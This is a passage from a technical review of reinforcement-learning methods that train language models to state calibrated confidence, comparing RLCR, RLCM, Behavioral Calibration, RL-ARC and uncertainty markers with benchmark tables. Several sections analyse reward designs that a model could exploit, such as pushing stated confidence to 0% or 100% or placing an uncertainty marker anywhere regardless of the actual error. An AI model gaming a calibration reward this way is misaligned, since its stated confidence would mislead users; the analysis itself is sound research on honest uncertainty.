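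The average penalty is not a substitute for those scores, because it moves further below zero when the model solves more puzzles. A puzzle that the model never solves has a success rate of zero at every cut, and so a penalty of zero. The change from −0.018 to −0.298 on the harder version of Countdown may therefore reflect more solved puzzles rather than a large change in how confidence develops. The easier version is better evidence, because the penalty went from −0.276 to −0.444 while accuracy barely changed.

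### Stating a confidence for each claim

A developer can avoid forced answers and probes by having the model state more than one confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Behavioral Calibration, in which the model first reasons privately and then writes out a solution as a series of claims, each with a confidence and a short explanation of that confidence. Wu and colleagues assign no confidence values to the private reasoning because a sound step can lower the chance of success, as when the model correctly notices an error in an earlier step.

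No one marks the individual claims during training. The reward therefore combines their confidences into one value $q$ for the whole solution and scores it against the final answer. The score is the same as RLCR's, but Wu and colleagues derive it from the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. They rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" $2t - 1$, where $t$ is the threshold. If the model answers whenever its confidence is at least $t$, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

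$$\int_0^q (\pm 1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = \pm q + q - q^2$$

with a plus sign for a right answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. That is $2q - q^2$ or $-q^2$, which is exactly RLCR's reward. So RLCR in effect trains a model to serve users with every level of caution at once. Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method, giving the model a different random threshold in each prompt, but the model's refusals hardly depended on the number.

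They tested two ways to combine the confidences. The first multiplies them, as if errors in different claims were independent. If a wrong solution has ten claims with 80% confidence in each, the product is about 11%. That is suitably low for the whole solution, but the individual confidences are much too high. The second takes the lowest confidence. To get the same 11%, the model has to give at least one claim a confidence of 11%, which encourages it to identify the weakest one.

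The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 judged the individual claims, but it saw the correct final answer while doing so, which may have influenced its verdicts. Claim confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 with the minimum and 0.74 with the product, up from 0.62 before training.

For whole solutions, a model trained to state a single confidence did at least as well. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the product and 0.86 for the minimum, but with 100 problems these differences are too small to rank the models reliably. All three models were slightly more accurate than one trained only for correctness, and their calibration error was less than half as large. Splitting the confidence among claims may help a reader find an error, but it didn't improve confidence in the final answer.

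Confidence scores for individual claims don't always help readers find errors, either. In one sample solution, the model put an entire derivation into the first claim and gave it 100% confidence. The second claim, also at 100%, was that the first was correct, and in the third the model expressed slight doubt about the wording of the problem. These scores wouldn't help a reader work out which step of the derivation might be wrong.

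### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Gukhyeon Lee and SangKeun Lee have the model state only two numbers, one for its answer and one for its reasoning. Both come after the answer, along with a written analysis of how sure the model is. The reward starts from RLCR's and subtracts a further penalty. If $q$ is the confidence in the answer and $s$ the confidence in the reasoning, the penalty is

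$$\begin{cases} 0.4\,(q-s)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,s^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model states 90% confidence in its answer and 60% in its reasoning. If the answer is right, RLCR's reward would be 0.99. The two confidences differ by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036 and the reward drops to 0.954. If the answer is wrong, RLCR's reward would be −0.81. The penalty for confidence in the reasoning is 0.15 × 0.6² = 0.054, which lowers the reward to −0.864.

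These penalties slightly weaken the incentive for honesty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 67% confidence in the answer and 58% in the reasoning. At a 50% chance, the best values are about 47% and 34%. The confidence in the answer shifts by at most three points, which does little harm, especially in a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

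The confidence in the reasoning is harder to interpret. RL-ARC trains it as a second output and scores it by whether the final answer is right, without checking the reasoning itself. The confidence that earns the most reward therefore depends only on how likely the final answer is to be right. If a model reaches the right answer through a mistake, it still earns more reward by stating high confidence in that reasoning.

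The next table gives average math results after training on Big-Math. The classifier is a separate model that judges the responses of the model trained only for correctness.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same, with classifier | 56.9% | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Behavioral Calibration | 54.8% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
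| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same, with classifier | 66.6% | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Behavioral Calibration | 66.0% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 |

RL-ARC has the lowest average ECE for both models, but the averages give a set of 30 AIME problems as much weight as 1,000 Big-Math problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and RLCR solved two. That difference accounts for 1.3 of RL-ARC's 1.7-point lead in average accuracy. AIME also accounts for most of its lead in average ECE. On Big-Math, RLCR had the lower ECE, at 0.03 compared with 0.06 for RL-ARC.

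Lee and Lee also shuffled RL-ARC's confidence values at random among Qwen2.5-7B's answers. ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22. So on familiar mathematics, most of RL-ARC's advantage in ECE over RLCR came from a better overall mix of high and low values, and little came from giving higher values to correct answers. The separate classifier also ranked this model's answers much better than RL-ARC did.

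The results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters are more convincing because they hold on larger test sets. Compared with RLCR, RL-ARC lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 on Big-Math and from 0.23 to 0.17 on MATH-500, and accuracy was five points higher on both. But ECE was slightly worse on GSM8K. RL-ARC looks like a modest improvement on RLCR that varies with the model, and it requires only one extra number per response.

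Behavioral Calibration's AUROC of 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B is no better than chance and far below what Wu and colleagues reported for their model. Lee and Lee started from a base model, which may have been less able to give a meaningful confidence for each claim than the newer model Wu and colleagues started from, which already followed instructions.

### Where in a trace confidence predicts correctness

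Any reward or alarm that uses confidence partway through a trace works only if that confidence helps predict whether the final answer is correct. How well it predicts this depends on its position in the trace and on how developers trained the model.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems. The first version was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct traces, and the second by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own traces and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates, which reflects certainty about wording as well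 as about the answer.

Before it began to reason, the reinforcement-learning version tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail, with an average AUROC of 0.32 for predicting which problems it would solve. Its confidence became informative after it had committed to an approach. The researchers sampled many traces per problem and took a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of traces, which raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

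The distilled version showed nearly the reverse. Its confidence before reasoning was the best of the three, with an AUROC of 0.64, but later in the reasoning its confidence could be higher for wrong traces than for right ones. Voting among its most confident traces lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5%. The fine-tuned version had the steadiest confidence gap between right and wrong traces, which made it the best suited to early stopping. On AIME 2024, dropping low-confidence traces partway raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% and used 30% of the tokens.

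Averaging confidence over a whole trace can therefore mix useful values with misleading ones. When Li and colleagues used only the part of the trace where the reinforcement-learning version's confidence was reliable, voting accuracy rose slightly further, to 63.5%. Half of their test sets have just 30 problems, so these figures are uncertain. Still, a developer who plans to reward or monitor a model's confidence at a certain point in its reasoning should first check that confidence predicts correctness at that point in that model.

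Changes in confidence during the reasoning can also indicate whether the answer will be right. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, summarised the uncertainty in each trace by its average level in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier using these features predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC on GSM8K of 0.73 to 0.81 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly in traces that led to right answers.

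The best early result was an AUROC of 0.80 by the 300th token, but a small model's whole solution to a school-level word problem may be only a few hundred tokens long, so the 300th token may come near the end. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, two of the five models scored barely above chance. The shape of the uncertainty curve is a promising signal for some models and tasks, but not yet a general one.

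A signal can also change too late to show where the reasoning went wrong. Wu and colleagues examined the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the final reward after each token. At the end of a response, the critic's estimate was a very good confidence score, with the lowest calibration error of all their methods on BeyondAIME. Partway through, the estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. A reward that penalised every such fall could make a model less likely to write down the contradictions it finds.

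*Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025) describes a reward that uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, to find where a trace goes off track, and combines this with the error of the stated confidence. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a signal may need different treatment early and late in the trace.

### What these methods cost

The methods differ a great deal in what they require, both in training and afterwards.

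| Method | Extra work in training | What a user needs to get a confidence |
|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Several forced answers at each cut, and a probe | The probe and the model's activations |
| Progressive confidence shaping | 60 forced answers per trace | A separate method, since shaping provides no confidence |
| Behavioral Calibration | A confidence and an explanation for each claim | Only the text |
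| RL-ARC | One more stated number | Only the text |

With eight responses per question, progressive confidence shaping requires 480 forced answers for every question in every round of training. Each one is short, and the model can reuse its computation for the prefix, so they take much less compute than 480 full traces. Wang, Zuo and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with four H100 processors, which is within reach of a university group. However, their model was small, and longer traces would need more cuts or wider gaps between them.

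Access is often a bigger obstacle than computing power. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface usually can't see its activations or force an answer partway through, so only the company can offer the kind of confidence RLCM produces. Token-based signals require less access. Grünefeld and colleagues tested a measure that takes a lot of extra computation through the whole model at each token, but features based on next-token probabilities alone predicted correctness slightly better. Anyone who can see those probabilities can compute these features, but they also need a set of traces with known outcomes to train the classifier.

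## Experiments that compare the two approaches directly

Most calibration methods that have been compared differ in several ways at once, so the comparisons can't show which difference mattered. An ablation removes or changes one part of a method and keeps the rest. Three of the papers on calibration rewards include ablations that are relevant to the choice between output training and process shaping. A fourth paper trains a model to express uncertainty either after its answer or during its reasoning.

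### A reward compared with a prompt

Damani and colleagues had trained two models on HotpotQA, one with RLCR and one only for correctness. They tested each with and without the passage of doubts to separate the effect of the passage from that of RLCR's reward.

| Calibration reward in training | Passage of doubts in the test | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
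| No | No | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| No | Yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Yes | No | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Yes | Yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The reward lowered ECE by 0.28 without the passage and by 0.31 with it. The passage lowered ECE by 0.03 without the reward and by 0.06 with it. On average, the reward had more than six times the effect of the passage. The gap was smaller on six datasets that the models hadn't been trained on, where the reward lowered ECE by 0.18 to 0.20 and the passage lowered it by 0.05 to 0.07.

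The correctness-only model is overconfident, so adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its average confidence, which is about 100% without the passage and 96% with it. The model wrote about 130 extra tokens, mostly about what might be wrong, but barely lowered its stated confidence.

The passage may improve ranking more than these ECE figures suggest. The comparison doesn't include AUROC, but the Brier scores hint at this. A model with 62% accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24. The RLCR model scored 0.23 without the passage, only slightly better, and 0.21 with it.

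The third row of the table doesn't show what the reward would do by itself. That model had written the passage throughout its training, and the researchers told it to leave the passage out only during the test. Practice at writing doubts may have improved its stated confidence even when it didn't write them. The shorter format was also new to the model, which may have made its confidence worse. In the guessing game that Damani and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, they didn't ask for the passage and ECE was still 0.02, which is some evidence that the reward can work without it. But the game needs little reasoning, since the best prediction is the outcome that has come up most often.

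The second row has a similar problem. The correctness-only model had never practised writing doubts, so this row measures the effect of an unfamiliar prompt. A model trained to write the passage but rewarded only for right answers might do better, but the experiment doesn't include one. Some of the 0.03 difference between the two correctness-only rows may also come from how the researchers asked for the confidence. They asked for a number between 0 and 1 when the model wrote the passage, but otherwise added an unfinished sentence for it to complete with a number from 0 to 100.

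All four versions reasoned before they answered, so the experiment can't show how much ordinary reasoning contributes. The reward may also have changed that reasoning through shared credit. The comparison uses one base model with seven billion parameters. Damani and colleagues trained two other models with RLCR but didn't repeat the comparison on them.

Their experiment with separate classifiers helps explain why the passage adds so little. The passage helped only the two smaller classifiers, so it seems mainly to spell out weaknesses that a more capable classifier can find in the solution. The correctness-only model is the same size as the largest classifier and could presumably learn to find them too, but its training didn't teach it to lower its stated confidence when it did. The test isn't perfectly controlled, because the solutions may also have differed. The responses with doubts came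 from the RLCR model, and those without came from the correctness-only model.

### The same reward at the end of a trace or within it

Wang, Zuo and colleagues tested whether a calibration reward works better when applied at the end of the trace or at several points within it. They trained four versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, two with a Brier penalty and two with a reward based on RLCM's confidence margin. In each pair, one version had its confidence scored only at the end of the trace, and the other at intermediate prefixes. In all four, a probe trained alongside the model supplied the confidence, and the calibration term had a weight of 0.1.

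The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Reward | Where it applies | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | End of the trace | 0.224 (49.6%) | 0.317 (36.6%) | 0.200 (56.4%) |
| Brier | Prefixes | 0.064 (49.3%) | 0.171 (35.0%) | 0.100 (54.9%) |
| Margin | End of the trace | 0.122 (45.6%) | 0.201 (32.8%) | 0.126 (52.6%) |
| Margin | Prefixes (RLCM) | 0.061 (49.2%) | 0.123 (36.0%) | 0.068 (56.0%) |

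Moving the Brier penalty from the end to the prefixes lowered ECE by 0.160 on AIME 2024, 0.146 on AIME 2025 and 0.100 on OlympiadBench, while accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. With the margin, the same change lowered ECE by 0.06 to 0.08 and raised accuracy by more than three points on all three benchmarks.

These gains look less impressive beside a model trained with no calibration reward. After correctness-only training, a probe had an ECE of about 0.1 on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench and about 0.2 on AIME 2025. With the Brier penalty at the end of the trace, ECE was far worse on all three sets. With the penalty at the prefixes, it was better than the correctness-only model's on the two AIME sets and slightly worse on OlympiadBench. So most of the improvement from moving the penalty came from undoing harm it had done at the end. RLCM beat the correctness-only model on all three sets, which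 makes it the stronger evidence for rewards within the trace. The baseline isn't an exact match, though, because the researchers trained its probe after the reinforcement learning, on prefixes from only 80 problems.

It is unclear why the penalty at the end did so much harm. All of the calibration error it produced was overconfidence. On AIME 2025, the probe's average confidence was about 68%, while the model got 37% of its answers right. Noisier feedback may be one cause. At the end of the trace, the reward compares one confidence value with one right-or-wrong outcome. At the prefixes, it compares each of several confidence values with the share of right answers among four forced answers and averages the results, which is less noisy. The experiment therefore changes the amount and precision of the feedback as well as its position.

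The comparison between the Brier penalty and the margin isn't fully matched either. RLCM's margin subtracts the confidence in unpromising prefixes. The end-of-trace version adds a tenth of the confidence only when the answer is right, so it never discourages confidence in a wrong answer. This may be part of the reason it did worse than RLCM. The two versions that score prefixes are easier to compare. The margin had the lower ECE on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, and the two differed by only 0.003 on AIME 2024. RLCM's remaining error on OlympiadBench was almost all underconfidence, while the Brier version's was all overconfidence.

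All the versions trained for 600 updates with six responses per question. This matches the number of steps but not the computing power, since rewards on prefixes require forced answers. The paper doesn't compare the total computing power used or report repeated training runs with different random seeds. The AIME sets are small, so OlympiadBench gives the steadier estimate. The benefit of scoring prefixes appears on all three sets, but they aren't independent tests of the training, because an unusually good or bad run would affect all of them.

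### Why the two results are compatible

Damani and colleagues found that a Brier reward on the final confidence removed most of the calibration error. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that a Brier penalty on the final confidence did worse than any alternative in their experiment. These results don't contradict each other, because the first experiment compares a reward on the final confidence with a prompt for doubts, the second compares it with a reward on prefixes, and neither tests all three.

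An RLCR model writes its own confidence, so the reward can directly make it more likely to write 60% instead of 95% after a given trace and answer. In the experiment with prefixes, the probe supplies the number and the reward doesn't train the probe, so the reward can only make some traces more likely than others. Even the version that scores the end of the trace, which still counts as output training, therefore works entirely through the reasoning.

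The calibration term also differs in strength. In RLCR, a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one, and the Brier penalty can reach one point. In the prefix experiment, a right answer scores two points more and the penalty can't exceed 0.1, so the penalty is twenty times weaker relative to the reward for correctness.

So a developer whose model states its own confidence has good reason to prefer a reward to a prompt for doubts, at least on questions like HotpotQA's. A developer who reads confidence with a probe has some reason to apply the reward to prefixes. Neither experiment can show whether a reward on prefixes would improve stated confidence more than RLCR does. Testing that would require training one model on the same questions four ways: with a reward on its final stated confidence, with a reward on the confidence it states at several prefixes, with both, and with neither.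 The runs would need the same readout, similar amounts of computing power and several random seeds.

### Adding a penalty for confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* comes close to such a test because it also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. It adds two terms to RLCR's reward. One penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and the other discourages a gap between confidence in the reasoning and confidence in the answer when the answer is right. Lee and Lee trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with each term left out, then tested them on six other kinds of questions.

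| Penalty on wrong answers | Agreement term on right answers | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 47.5% | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Yes | No | 47.1% | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Yes | Yes | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The penalty lowered ECE by 0.05, with or without the agreement term. The agreement term raised ECE by 0.01 whether or not the penalty was used, although it slightly improved accuracy. AUROC stayed close to chance throughout. The penalty most likely made the model less confident in general without making it better at recognising its mistakes.

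In theory, the penalty alone shouldn't change the confidence in the answer at all. If $q$ is the confidence in the answer, $s$ the confidence in the reasoning and $p$ the answer's chance of being right, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2 - 0.15\,(1-p)\,s^2$$

The best value of $q$ is still $p$, as in RLCR, but the best value of $s$ is zero, however good the reasoning is. A model that fully followed this incentive would state zero confidence in all of its reasoning, so $s$ would be useless.

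The effect on ECE probably arises because training rewards or penalizes a response as a whole. Responses with high confidence in the reasoning usually also have high confidence in the answer, so penalizing the first makes both less common. The prompt also lists confidence in the reasoning first, and a low number there may lower the confidence given for the answer. Either way, including confidence in the reasoning would further discourage overconfidence, and the gain wouldn't depend on whether the model had judged its reasoning well.

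The size of the gain is also uncertain. The standard version, with a penalty weight of 0.15 and an agreement weight of 0.4, had an ECE of 0.16. Weights of 0.10 and 0.30 gave an ECE of 0.20, the same as RLCR, and weights of 0.60 and 0.08 gave 0.19. These differences are nearly as large as the gain, so some of it may be due to chance in individual training runs.

The first row of the table is ordinary RLCR, which doesn't ask for a confidence in the reasoning, so the ablation can't isolate the effect of asking for one. The second row suggests that asking for it does little unless the reward also penalises it. Lee and Lee also tried averaging the two confidences. ECE was 0.25 with an arithmetic mean and 0.23 with a geometric mean, both worse than RLCR.

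### A final confidence or a marker during the reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model in two ways. One version states its confidence after its answer. The other writes an "uncertain" marker in its reasoning at points where it may be going wrong. The versions differ in their rewards and in the form of the signal as well as its position, so the experiment compares two complete methods.

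The reward for the final confidence is $q$ if the answer is right and $-q$ if it is wrong. For an answer with chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$pq - (1-p)q = q(2p-1)$$

The expected reward rises with $q$ if $p$ is above one half and falls if $p$ is below it, so the best confidence to state is either 100% or 0%. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.28 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule. It also does little to encourage effort on hard questions, because when $p$ is below one half, the most the model can expect is zero, whether its answer has a 10% or a 45% chance of being right.

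Even so, calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a second test with 1,000 questions, ECE was 0.036. Rescaling the original model's confidence afterwards brought ECE only to 0.166 at best, and supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels brought it to 0.204.

The trained model must have stated many confidence values between 0% and 100%, because its ECE and Brier score are far apart. If it had stated only 0% and 100%, each squared error would be 0 or 1, and the two scores would be equal. The values in between were also informative, because a model that stated 36% for every answer would have a worse Brier score, 0.23.

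Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to training that makes confident wrong responses less likely. They don't discuss in the main text why the model stopped short of the extremes that the reward favours. A plausible reason is that training ended before confidence reached them. The original model was very confident but right only about a third of the time, so on most questions the reward pushed its confidence down. The push is stronger on harder questions, because the factor $2p-1$ is −0.8 when $p$ is 0.1 but only −0.2 when $p$ is 0.4. Partway through training, confidence could therefore be lowest on the hardest questions and spread over much of the scale, which would look like good calibration. Further training would drive confidence towards 0% or 100% and make ECE worse again.

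If this explanation is right, the low ECE depends on when training stops. Anyone who uses this reward should track ECE and the spread of stated confidences on held-out questions during training. RLCR's reward is safer because the model maximises it by stating its true confidence. However, Guo and colleagues report that stated confidences collapsed to extreme values when they trained with a regression-style reward. A squared-error reward should favour intermediate values, so the cause may have been another part of the set-up, such as a missing reward for correctness.

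The share of wrong answers with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The paper also describes this as a shift from "epistemic" errors, which come from missing knowledge, to "aleatoric" ones, which come from chance or ambiguity, but that claim is weaker. In one place, the paper defines an epistemic error as any wrong answer with more than 50% confidence, which doesn't show why the answer was wrong. In another, a language model classifies the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the confidence. The two methods could easily classify the same error differently.

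### What the marker's reward encourages

In the version with the marker, a right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without. Using the marker gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below about 57%. The marker therefore amounts to a statement that the chance of being right is below a fixed threshold, much like "I don't know" in the grading scheme from Kalai and colleagues.

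Like RLCR's reward, this one uses only the final answer to decide whether the model was right to express doubt, so it doesn't depend on whether the marker appears near the actual mistake. A model could earn just as much by always putting the marker at the start. In practice, the first markers were spread across the whole length of the responses, which suggests that the model reacted to something in its reasoning, but the paper doesn't check whether they marked the faulty steps.

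The marker did make many more errors visible. On 1,000 test questions, unmarked factual mistakes fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers. Accuracy across six datasets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but probably because of formatting. The grading used a final answer line, which 58.9% of responses included before training and 99.9% after. Among responses with that line, about 30% were right before training and 29% after.

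### Using each signal to decide when to search

Guo and colleagues then used both signals to decide when a model should search for evidence. The model first answered 500 questions from each of five datasets without searching. Its uncertainty signal determined whether it then searched once, and if it did, it answered again using the text it had found. The accuracy below counts only answers that exactly match the reference answer.

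| Method | Accuracy | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| Original model, stated confidence | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Original model, marker | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier method for timing searches | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |
| Trained final confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |

The original model rarely triggered a search with either signal, so prompting alone again worked less well than training. The two trained versions had similar accuracy, but the one with a final confidence searched less often. Its accuracy lead may be larger than reported, because its scores on the five datasets average 43.6%, not the 41.6% given in the table. The version with the marker scored 3.4 points higher on TriviaQA but 11 points lower on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On MuSiQue, whose questions require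 several facts, it triggered a search 94% of the time and still scored about four points lower.

Both trained versions did much better than the other methods, but it's unclear how much of that lead comes from better decisions about when to search and how much from better use of the search results, because the experiment didn't test the trained models searching every time or never. Better use of the results probably matters, since without the new training, searching on every question brought accuracy to only 28.4%.

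The test also does not use the marker's main advantage, which is that a system could step in during the reasoning, before a wrong assumption affects the rest of the answer. The search happens only after the model has finished its first answer, when a final confidence is also available. A fairer test would pause the model at the marker, search for the missing fact and let the model continue from there.

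### Changes inside the model

The same paper gives direct evidence on whether training the final confidence also changes the reasoning. Guo and colleagues compared each trained version's next-token probabilities with the original model's. Training the final confidence changed them almost only at the digits of the stated number, while training the marker also changed the probabilities of the words around the marker.

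The researchers then compared activations using centered kernel alignment, a measure that equals 1 when two models arrange a set of inputs in the same pattern. The measure stayed at 1.0 in every layer at the position of the stated confidence but fell in the later layers at the marker, although both kinds of training had changed the model's parameters by similar amounts. Guo and colleagues conclude that the version trained to state its confidence learned to report uncertainty that the original model already represented, while the version trained to write the marker had to build a new internal state first.

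This suggests that a reward on the final confidence can leave the reasoning almost untouched, even when every token shares the credit. But Jang and colleagues found longer traces with more self-checking after they trained only the confidence tokens, and Ma and colleagues found lower accuracy when calibration and correctness shared credit. The effect on reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model and the training method. The researchers also applied the activation measure only at the position of the signal, not along the whole trace, and even when its value is near 1, small changes can affect what the model writes. A developer who needs to keep the reasoning unchanged should compare accuracy, trace length and the traces themselves before and after training.

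## Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar questions

A model can look well calibrated on familiar questions without being able to tell which of its answers are right. Suppose it gets 80% of its training questions right and learns to state that average as its confidence every time. On new questions of the same kind, its ECE is zero. On a harder task it gets only 40% right but still states 80%, so its ECE there is 0.40.

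Tests on out-of-distribution questions, the kinds absent from a model's training, can show whether gains in calibration carry over. They are also closer to ordinary use, since people rarely ask only the kinds of questions a developer trained the model on.

A model that states 50% confidence in every answer has a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions, because its squared error is 0.25 whether an answer is right or wrong. If a trained model scores worse than 0.25, it would get a better Brier score by stating 50% every time.

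### RLCR and classifiers after training on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other datasets, which cover facts, science, mathematics and common sense. The table gives averages over the six.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only training | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
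| Same, with token probability | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Same, with log-loss classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same, with squared-error classifier | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Same, with linear probe | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Training only for correctness made calibration worse than the base model's, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error. RLCR is also the only method in the table with a Brier score below 0.25.

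RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.23 that a model with the same accuracy on each dataset would get by always stating 50% confidence. Most of the drop from 0.46 therefore shows only that the model stopped reporting certainty. RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence that something useful carried over, because a constant confidence would score 0.50.

The results on individual datasets show where the remaining error comes from. The next table lists the datasets from hardest to easiest for RLCR, and its last four columns give ECE.

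| Dataset | RLCR's accuracy | RLCR | Correctness only | Log-loss classifier | Squared-error classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

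RLCR was overconfident on the hardest questions, in SimpleQA, and underconfident on the easiest, in CommonsenseQA. Only 9% of its CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the ECE of 0.30, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, so few answers were right that most of the error must be overconfidence. If nearly all the error ran in one direction on each set, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a rise of only 15 points compared with a 79-point rise in accuracy.

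The correctness-only model has a much lower ECE on CommonsenseQA because its near-certainty happens to match its high accuracy, as on GSM8K after mathematics training. Its AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.50, against 0.73 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues call its good calibration there spurious.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model made up a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", added that this was not a well-known name in oceanography, and gave a confidence of 25%. That is still too high, since the model gets about one in eight SimpleQA questions right, but it is low enough that a user would know to check the answer.

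### How classifiers fail on new material

The two classifiers judged the same solutions and started from the same base model, differing only in their training loss. Their ECE was nearly the same on HotpotQA, but on GSM8K one had an ECE of 0.07 and the other 0.63. On SimpleQA, the classifier with the lower ECE on GSM8K had the higher one.

The squared-error classifier seems to have given low confidence almost everywhere. On GSM8K, its confidence probably averaged about 17%, although 80% of the answers were right. The log-loss classifier's confidence probably averaged about 76% on SimpleQA, where 12% of the answers were right. The linear probe did even worse on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.81, which puts its average confidence near 10% for answers that were right 91% of the time. A developer who tested these tools only on HotpotQA would not have seen these errors.

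RLCR's confidence stayed better calibrated on unfamiliar questions, and Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The model writes out its doubts before it states a number. It uses the same parameters for solving and judging, so its confidence can draw on what it computed while solving. And its accuracy keeps changing during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting instead of settling on one average.

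Their other runs help to separate these reasons. The passage of doubts explains only a small part of the gain, since leaving it out raised average ECE on the six datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. The version that continued from the correctness-only model with a masked Brier score also wrote doubts and judged its own work, but its AUROC on unfamiliar questions was 0.57, no better than the classifiers', and its ECE was 0.25. This points towards the third reason, that the gain comes from learning to answer and to judge at the same time. But as Damani and colleagues note, the correctness-only model may have been a poor starting point, because its outputs may already have lost much of their variety.

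The choice of scoring rule hardly mattered here. RLCR with log loss had the same average ECE and an AUROC of 0.67. A reward for abstaining did much worse, with an ECE of 0.35.

The result also holds for other base models. With OLMo-2, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.20 on the six datasets, compared with 0.48 for correctness-only training. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.17 and 0.29, and RLCR's Brier score of 0.17 was well below the 50% baseline. Oddly, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on these unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA itself, where its ECE was 0.23.

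### Training on mathematics, and a fault in the answer field

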